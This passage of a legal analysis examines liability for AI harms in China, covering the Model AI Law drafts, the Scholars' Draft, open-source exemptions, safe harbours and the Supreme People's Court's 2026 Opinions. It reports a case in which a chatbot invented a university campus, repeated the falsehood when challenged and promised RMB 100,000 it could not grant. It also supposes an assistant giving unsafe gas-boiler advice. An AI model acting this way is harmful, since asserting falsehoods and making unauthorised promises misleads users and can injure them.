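| Can the defendant escape by proving that it was not at fault? | Yes | Article 85 provides no such defence | Yes |

People injured by critical AI would therefore do better under the Scholars' Draft than under version 1.0. Those injured by ordinary AI might also do slightly better, because Article 85 makes a provider liable if it has breached a duty and its AI has caused damage. A court might still require separate proof of fault, although the article does not require it.

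### Who pays when a free model causes an injury?

Suppose a company in Wuhan downloads a free open-source model, trains it further on repair manuals and sells the result as a home-repair assistant. The assistant tells a customer it is safe to open a gas boiler without shutting off the gas. The customer does so and is badly burned, and the treatment costs RMB 300,000.

Under the Scholars' Draft, the main defendant would be the Wuhan company, because Article 90 makes those who build on a foundation model liable if their AI breaks the law and harms others. The customer's burden of proof would depend on whether the assistant was critical AI. This is unclear, because Article 50 does not specify how direct the effect on life must be. Advice about gas can kill people, as can advice from almost any general chatbot. If the assistant was ordinary AI, the customer would have to prove a breach, perhaps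 of the duty to assess safety risks before launch. The customer could instead claim that the assistant was a defective product, if a court accepted that it was a product.

The group that released the original model would face much less legal risk. Under Article 90, the provider of a foundation model is jointly liable if it knows or should know that others are using its model illegally and does nothing, but open-source models are exempt. Article 95 excludes free and open-source AI from the entire law, so the Article 90 exemption matters only for open-source models that are not free, such as one whose licence charges large companies.

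The Civil Code would still apply to a releaser outside the scope of the Scholars' Draft. The customer could sue for carelessness but would have to prove it without relying on any of the draft's duties, such as its rules on risk assessment and data quality.

Under the Model AI Law, the Wuhan company would also be the main defendant, because it provides the assistant. If version 2.0 kept version 1.0's rule on compensation, the customer would face the same burden of proof as the patient in the penicillin case. The releaser could have its liability reduced or removed if its AI was both free and open source and met certain conditions. Zhou Hui does not state these conditions or say whether the relief covers compensation as well as fines. If it covers only fines, the customer could still sue the releaser under the draft.

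The Wuhan company might try to use the same rules by publishing its assistant for free, with all the files, and earning its money from selling boiler parts. The assistant would then seem to fall outside the Scholars' Draft, even though the company had a commercial reason for offering it. Under version 2.0, the company could at least apply for relief, but whether it succeeded would depend on conditions that the draft does not state.

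A clear rule about who is liable would not fully compensate the customer if the Wuhan company had only RMB 50,000 left and no insurance. The customer would be RMB 250,000 short, and under the Scholars' Draft could recover it from the releaser only by proving carelessness under general law. The Scholars' Draft encourages AI companies to buy insurance and lets victims claim directly from the insurer, but it does not require anyone to be insured.

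### The case for and against open-source relief

Han Xuzhi, who also co-wrote the Scholars' Draft, argues in the symposium that those who release open-source models cannot effectively control what others do with them. Han also thinks extra duties would damage the open-source ecosystem, on which the AI industry depends. Cheng recommends exempting open-source models because the AI supply chain now includes data suppliers, model developers, content processors and distributors, and lawmakers, in Cheng's view, tend to put liability on service providers even when those providers have little control.

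The argument about control is convincing for misuse, because the releaser cannot switch off a copy that someone has downloaded and retrained to write fraudulent messages. But the releaser did control the training and testing before release. If it knew the model gave dangerous advice about gas and published it without a warning, the Wuhan company's later changes do not excuse that. The company may also have been unable to find the fault, especially if it never saw the original training data.

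The argument about the ecosystem is strongest for unpaid researchers, who might stop publishing if a single lawsuit could ruin them, but weaker for a large company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services. The Scholars' Draft does not distinguish between them. Its duties for large foundation models would not apply to a free open-source model, however capable. The draft also does not define "open source", so it is unclear whether a developer that publishes a model's weights but keeps its training data secret would qualify.

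There is a reasonable argument for making the company that adapts a model the main defendant. It chooses the purpose, earns the revenue and can test the finished product, and the customer knows whom to sue. The argument fails if that company is anonymous, insolvent or itself exempt, because the victim then bears the loss while everyone else benefits from open models.

Version 2.0's conditional relief is the better approach, provided that releasers can control what the conditions cover. The law could require them to test for serious dangers, publish the results and warn users about faults they discover later. These duties would take an unpaid researcher some work, but much less than monitoring every copy of the model. The law could also require companies that sell adapted models for risky uses to carry insurance, so that someone could compensate victims even when the releaser had done nothing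 wrong.

### Version 3.0's safe harbour

The team released version 3.0 on 29 March 2025 at an AI law forum, according to Legal Daily's *智能向善的新解法* (2025). A multilingual edition followed on 28 June. Version 3.0 appears to be the latest, and Liu and Ma were still citing it later that year.

In *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (2025), Zhou, Cao and colleagues summarise the new text and describe its safe harbour for liability arising from generative AI. They consider the safe harbour particularly useful where the cause of harm is uncertain or many parties contributed to the harm. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) describes it as an enhanced rule on service providers' "infringement liability". Neither account states what a provider must do to qualify.

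Article 87 of the Scholars' Draft shows how such a rule could work. If someone used an image generator to copy a character from a children's book, the publisher could send the provider a notice with initial evidence and proof of its identity. The provider would have to forward the notice to the user and take prompt action, such as blocking the instruction that produced the image or closing the user's account. If the provider acted too late, it would share liability with the user for the additional harm. A provider that knew or should have known about the infringement would have to act even without a notice.

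This procedure comes from rules for websites that store or link to other people's files, where removing the file or link usually solves the problem, but a generative model can produce the same picture again. Xiong Qi (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, nevertheless favours applying the notice rule by analogy. In Xiong's view, a provider may have to change the model's parameters if a particular instruction reliably reproduces infringing content. Wang Chongmin and Gu Jiayuan (2026), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者避风港规则的类型化重构*, argue against a uniform safe harbour because some kinds of output are much riskier than others. For outputs that barely change what the user put in, they would require providers to warn of the risk and promptly block infringing content.

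The scope of version 3.0's safe harbour matters as much as its conditions. The usual Chinese term for "infringement liability", 侵权责任, also means tort liability in general, including liability for physical injuries. If the safe harbour covers only infringing content, it would not affect the customer with the boiler. If it covers all torts and depends on prior notice, the Wuhan company could argue that nobody had warned it about the advice before the fire. A notice rule works poorly for such injuries because the first notice will usually come from someone who is already hurt.

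MLex also reports that version 3.0 would clarify fair use for training open-source foundation models. If the exception covers only those models, a company that keeps its model closed would still need permission or a statutory licence. This would give companies a strong reason to publish their models, which might then also qualify for the relief from liability.

### Small firms, whistleblowers and outdated laws

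Version 3.0 offers small and medium-sized companies tax incentives, third-party evaluation systems and incentives for open source, according to Zhou and colleagues. Cheng had argued in 2024 that treating all companies alike could give large ones an advantage, since small ones often know little about the rules, and had proposed simpler filing, easier entry to regulatory sandboxes and help with testing fees. An outside evaluator could spare a small company from hiring its own compliance staff, but the evaluation could become another expense if the company had to pay for it. The Scholars' Draft is more definite on computing power and would have the state ensure that small companies have access to public compute.

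Protection for whistleblowers could help injured people obtain evidence, which was difficult under version 1.0. An engineer who knew that the Wuhan company had skipped its safety tests could supply the evidence the customer needed. This would depend on whether the protection covered disclosures to victims and the public or only reports to the authority, and on what the engineer could claim if the company retaliated, but the summary specifies neither.

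Version 3.0 would also require a review of whether new and existing laws fit AI and its risks. The review could lead lawmakers to change a rule written for paper records that prevents hospitals from using safe software, which would help companies, or to clarify that product liability law covers software, which would help patients. The results would therefore depend heavily on who conducted the review and whether lawmakers had to respond to it, but the drafters' summary doesn't specify either.

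## 2026: what courts and lawmakers have decided

Chinese courts had to act without an AI law, because people were already suing over cloned voices and false accusations. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued nationwide guidance for such cases, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), usually called the Opinions in English. The 24 provisions draw on existing statutes because, as the court noted, China had no dedicated AI law. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* classifies the Opinions as a judicial policy document, not legislation or a formal judicial interpretation. They create no new law but carry considerable weight with lower courts.

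### Ordinary fault as the default

Under Provision 3, judges apply ordinary fault liability, from Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code, unless a law clearly provides for presumed fault or no-fault liability. Article 66 of version 1.0 would instead presume fault. To decide whether someone was at fault, and how seriously, judges consider:

- the setting in which the AI was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how much harm it could do;
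- what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible;
- how far a user could foresee and control the damage.

According to Zhao, the court reasoned that heavy liability could discourage innovation while the industry is young. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University told China Central Television in *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that the main dispute during drafting was whether the rules would hold back technology. Shen defended the resulting rules by saying that not developing is the greatest insecurity, a line Zhang Linghan had borrowed in 2024.

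But the court had little choice about the default, because no existing law presumes fault for AI in general. If enacted, Article 66 would become one of the exceptions that Provision 3 allows. The argument about innovation is therefore for lawmakers to settle.

Courts have more freedom to decide what counts as a product, and so who can claim without proving fault. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译：人工智能纠纷的司法适配逻辑*, explains that the Opinions place physical AI products such as self-driving cars under product liability. Sun distinguishes these from generative AI, which mainly produces information and does not directly injure anyone. This distinction is less convincing in the penicillin case, where the patient was injured because a doctor relied on such information.

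### The campus that did not exist

The Hangzhou Internet Court had already applied the ordinary fault standard in a case about a chatbot. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026) describes the case as China's first lawsuit over an AI "hallucination", a false answer that a model presents as fact. In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and the answer included a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated the error and offered RMB 100,000 in compensation if it was wrong. It admitted the mistake only after Liang supplied the university's own admissions information. It then suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, and Liang sued there for RMB 9,999.

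The court held that the promise did not bind the company. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot make a binding promise or act as the company's agent. The company had not used the chatbot to make an offer of its own, and had never indicated it would honour whatever the chatbot generated. The court also thought ordinary users had no good reason to rely on such a promise. A shop that sets up a chatbot to approve refunds would find it much harder to use this defence, because it would be using the chatbot to communicate its own decisions.

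The court treated the chatbot as a service and did not apply no-fault liability. It reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific purpose that its quality can be tested against, that its answers are not usually very dangerous, and that the provider cannot adequately predict or control them. It added that no-fault liability might restrict the industry. The first reason would be weaker for the Chengdu company's summaries, because a hospital can test them against the original records.

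Liang claimed only financial loss, so the court asked whether the company had breached a duty of care. It said a provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods for improving accuracy. The warnings must be immediate in certain situations where a user has a lot at stake. The court found that the company was not at fault. The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, and it used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering.

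Cheng Xiao, a Tsinghua law professor who commented on the judgment, notes that a provider is at fault whenever its chatbot generates prohibited content, but only has to make a reasonable effort to ensure accuracy. For prohibited content, "ordinary fault" is therefore close to no-fault liability.

Liang also failed on harm and causation. There was no evidence of a missed application or extra costs, and the court found that the false answer had not materially affected Liang's decision about where to apply. It dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

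Presumed fault would not have changed this result. Article 66 requires damage, which Liang could not prove, and the company's warnings and retrieval system would probably have disproved fault anyway. The rule would matter more if the facts were different:

| Facts | Ordinary fault | Article 66 of version 1.0 | No-fault liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the court found them | Liang loses | Liang loses | Liang loses |
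| Liang proves a loss that the answer caused; the company proves that it took care | Liang loses | Liang loses | Liang wins |
| Liang proves the same loss; the company kept no logs and cannot show what care it took | Liang probably loses | Liang probably wins | Liang wins |

The second and third rows assume that the law covers purely financial losses. In the third, the missing logs help Liang in two ways under version 1.0. The company breached a duty by not keeping them, which triggers the presumption of fault, and it struggles to rebut that presumption without them. Presumed fault therefore matters most where the evidence is poor, as it often is in disputes over AI.

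### Notices, evidence and open source

Provision 7 resembles the safe harbour in version 3.0. If a chatbot falsely describes a teacher as a convicted thief, the teacher can send the provider a notice with initial evidence and proof of identity. The provider is liable for the resulting damage if it does not promptly take steps such as stopping the false output. A user who deliberately prompted the chatbot to make the accusation is also liable. Si Yanli, a deputy director at the court, explains in Lv (2026), *China’s Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*, that providers cannot foresee every input or check every output, but can act once someone notifies them.

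*技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the court's judicial committee insisted that companies could not profit without bearing liability, and that it left open the use of Article 1197 of the Civil Code. Under that article, an online provider that knows or should know that a user is infringing someone's rights shares the liability if it does nothing, even if it has received no notice. The article is harder to apply when the model invented the accusation and no user was trying to cause harm.

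The Opinions limit this notice rule to personality rights and give reputation and privacy as examples, so the rule should not cover the boiler customer's burns. The Wuhan company could still argue that it was entitled to notice first, because the Civil Code also counts life and health as personality rights. A court would probably reject this argument, since notifying the company would not undo the burns.

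The Opinions help claimants with evidence more than version 1.0 does, at least in copyright cases. The owner of a work must first show that the AI generated the disputed content and that this content is substantially similar to the work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model operates. Judge Li Jian, quoted in China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026), defends this rule by saying that outsiders cannot obtain such evidence. The penicillin patient has the same problem but cannot use this copyright rule.

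The patient has a weaker option under a provision that Cheng Zijiao (2026) highlights in *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*. If a party holds documents or electronic data and refuses without good reason to produce them, the court may accept the other side's claim that the evidence would hurt the party holding it. This could offset some of the patient's disadvantage under ordinary fault liability, but the patient would still need to know which records to ask for.

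The Opinions also contain a version of the open-source relief proposed in version 2.0 of the Model AI Law. A court may find developers or providers not liable if they released some of the code modules needed to develop AI software as free and open source, and publicly explained the modules' functions and safety risks. The court's drafters, quoted by An Ranran (2026) in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*, make much the same argument about control as Han Xuzhi did in 2024. They add that those who release free software earn nothing from the licence.

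Unlike version 2.0's relief, this exemption has a stated condition, which releasers can meet. In *最高院出台新规：开源AI软件如何做风险披露才能真正免责？*, the lawyer You Yunting (2026) checked the licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, and found disclaimers of liability but no account of functions or risks. You Yunting doubts that these disclaimers would be enough. That may be too pessimistic, since the provision does not require the explanation to be in the licence, and a developer could publish it in a technical report. It is also unclear whether "some of the code modules" covers a complete model. Because the provision is in the part on intellectual property, a court might not apply it to the boiler customer's injury.

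The court declined to decide whether developers may train models on copyrighted works without permission. An reports that supporters of an exception compared training to human learning and warned that contacting every owner would cost too much. Opponents replied that models can reproduce the works or compete with them, and that current copyright law has no exception that covers training. If the opponents are right about current law, only a change such as version 2.0's statutory licence or fair-use exception would give developers a secure right to train on such works without permission.

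Under Provision 6, developers may generally train on lawfully public personal information within a reasonable scope, unless the person has expressly refused. They still need consent where the law requires it because the use would significantly affect the person. Unlike version 2.0's privacy relief, the court's rule is not limited to foundation models.

### Laws adopted and laws in preparation

Some of the draft's other ideas now have counterparts in legislation, but lawmakers may not have borrowed them from the draft. The promises of support are the clearest example, because version 1.0 had itself taken many of them from existing policy. In October 2025 lawmakers amended the Cybersecurity Law. Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) describes a new article in the draft amendment that called for more support for basic research and key algorithms, better AI infrastructure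 and ethical norms. Such general support gives the Chengdu start-up no more claim to processors or data than version 1.0's promotion chapter did.

On 6 November 2026 the national legislature's Standing Committee adopted a law on public-interest litigation by prosecutors, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. Article 67 of version 1.0 would let consumer organisations and other approved bodies sue as well, so they could still bring a case for the customers overcharged by RMB 5 each if prosecutors decided not to act.

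Lawmakers are also writing rules for particular uses of AI. In August 2026 they reviewed a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that includes a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). In the meantime, the Opinions cover accidents involving assisted driving. In the China Central Television interview, Shen explains that the driver, the manufacturer and the seller each pay according to their responsibility, which is the usual rule under the Civil Code.

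China still had no national AI statute on 4 November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The article reported that Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, had said the day before that the government would speed up work on "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation. Wang also promised faster work on separate laws for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Earlier in the year, the justice minister had spoken only of speeding up the study of AI legislation, so the official wording is now a little firmer. Neither official's reported remarks included a date for a bill.

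### Trust first, or one sector at a time

Scholars at the institute that produced the Model AI Law disagree about what should come next. Wang Yi (2026) calls for a dedicated AI law with trust as its central purpose in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*. Wang Yi argues that lawmakers keep trying to weigh efficiency, safety and innovation against one another, but that the technology changes too quickly for any balance to last. Trust would serve all three, because people who trust AI are more willing to use it and companies that trust the rules are more willing to invest. The law would set minimum standards for data security, explanations and traceable responsibility, ban discrimination and the misuse of data, and otherwise leave developers free.

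This account of why safety rules can help an industry is attractive, but it does not settle the conflicts that version 1.0 left open. The law would still have to choose, for example, whether a regulator should shut down flawed hospital software at once, which may earn patients' trust, or give companies time to repair it, which may earn the companies' trust. Wang Yi also relies on social theory about trust and gives no data on whether stricter rules lead more people to use AI.

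Wang Yi's proposal on liability is more specific and much stricter than the court's approach. Citing a 2025 article by Zhou Hui, who led the Model AI Law team, Wang Yi suggests presumed fault during design and development, a mix of no-fault and fault liability during training and deployment, and mainly no-fault liability once a system is serving the public. Under this proposal, the boiler customer would usually not have to prove that the Wuhan company was careless. Liang would still have lost, because no harm was proven. But dividing liability by stage could cause new disputes, because a dangerous answer given to the public may come from a mistake in training.

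Zhi Zhenfeng, of the same institute, and Dai Xin of Peking University favour a more gradual approach. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), which presents their views jointly, they support rules for individual sectors first, then a comprehensive law once conditions are ready, based on experience from court cases, local laws and pilot programmes. For now, they would concentrate on removing legal barriers to AI development and filling gaps in the law on data, intellectual property and liability.

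The sector approach works better for cars than for general chatbots. Lawmakers can write rules about drivers, manufacturers and accident records, but one chatbot may answer questions about medicine, gas boilers and university admissions. Wang Yi also warns that separate laws can overlap and define the same terms differently. Zhi and Dai want clearer rules on the responsibilities of developers, providers and users within three to five years. Until such rules exist, people injured by a chatbot's advice will usually have to prove fault.
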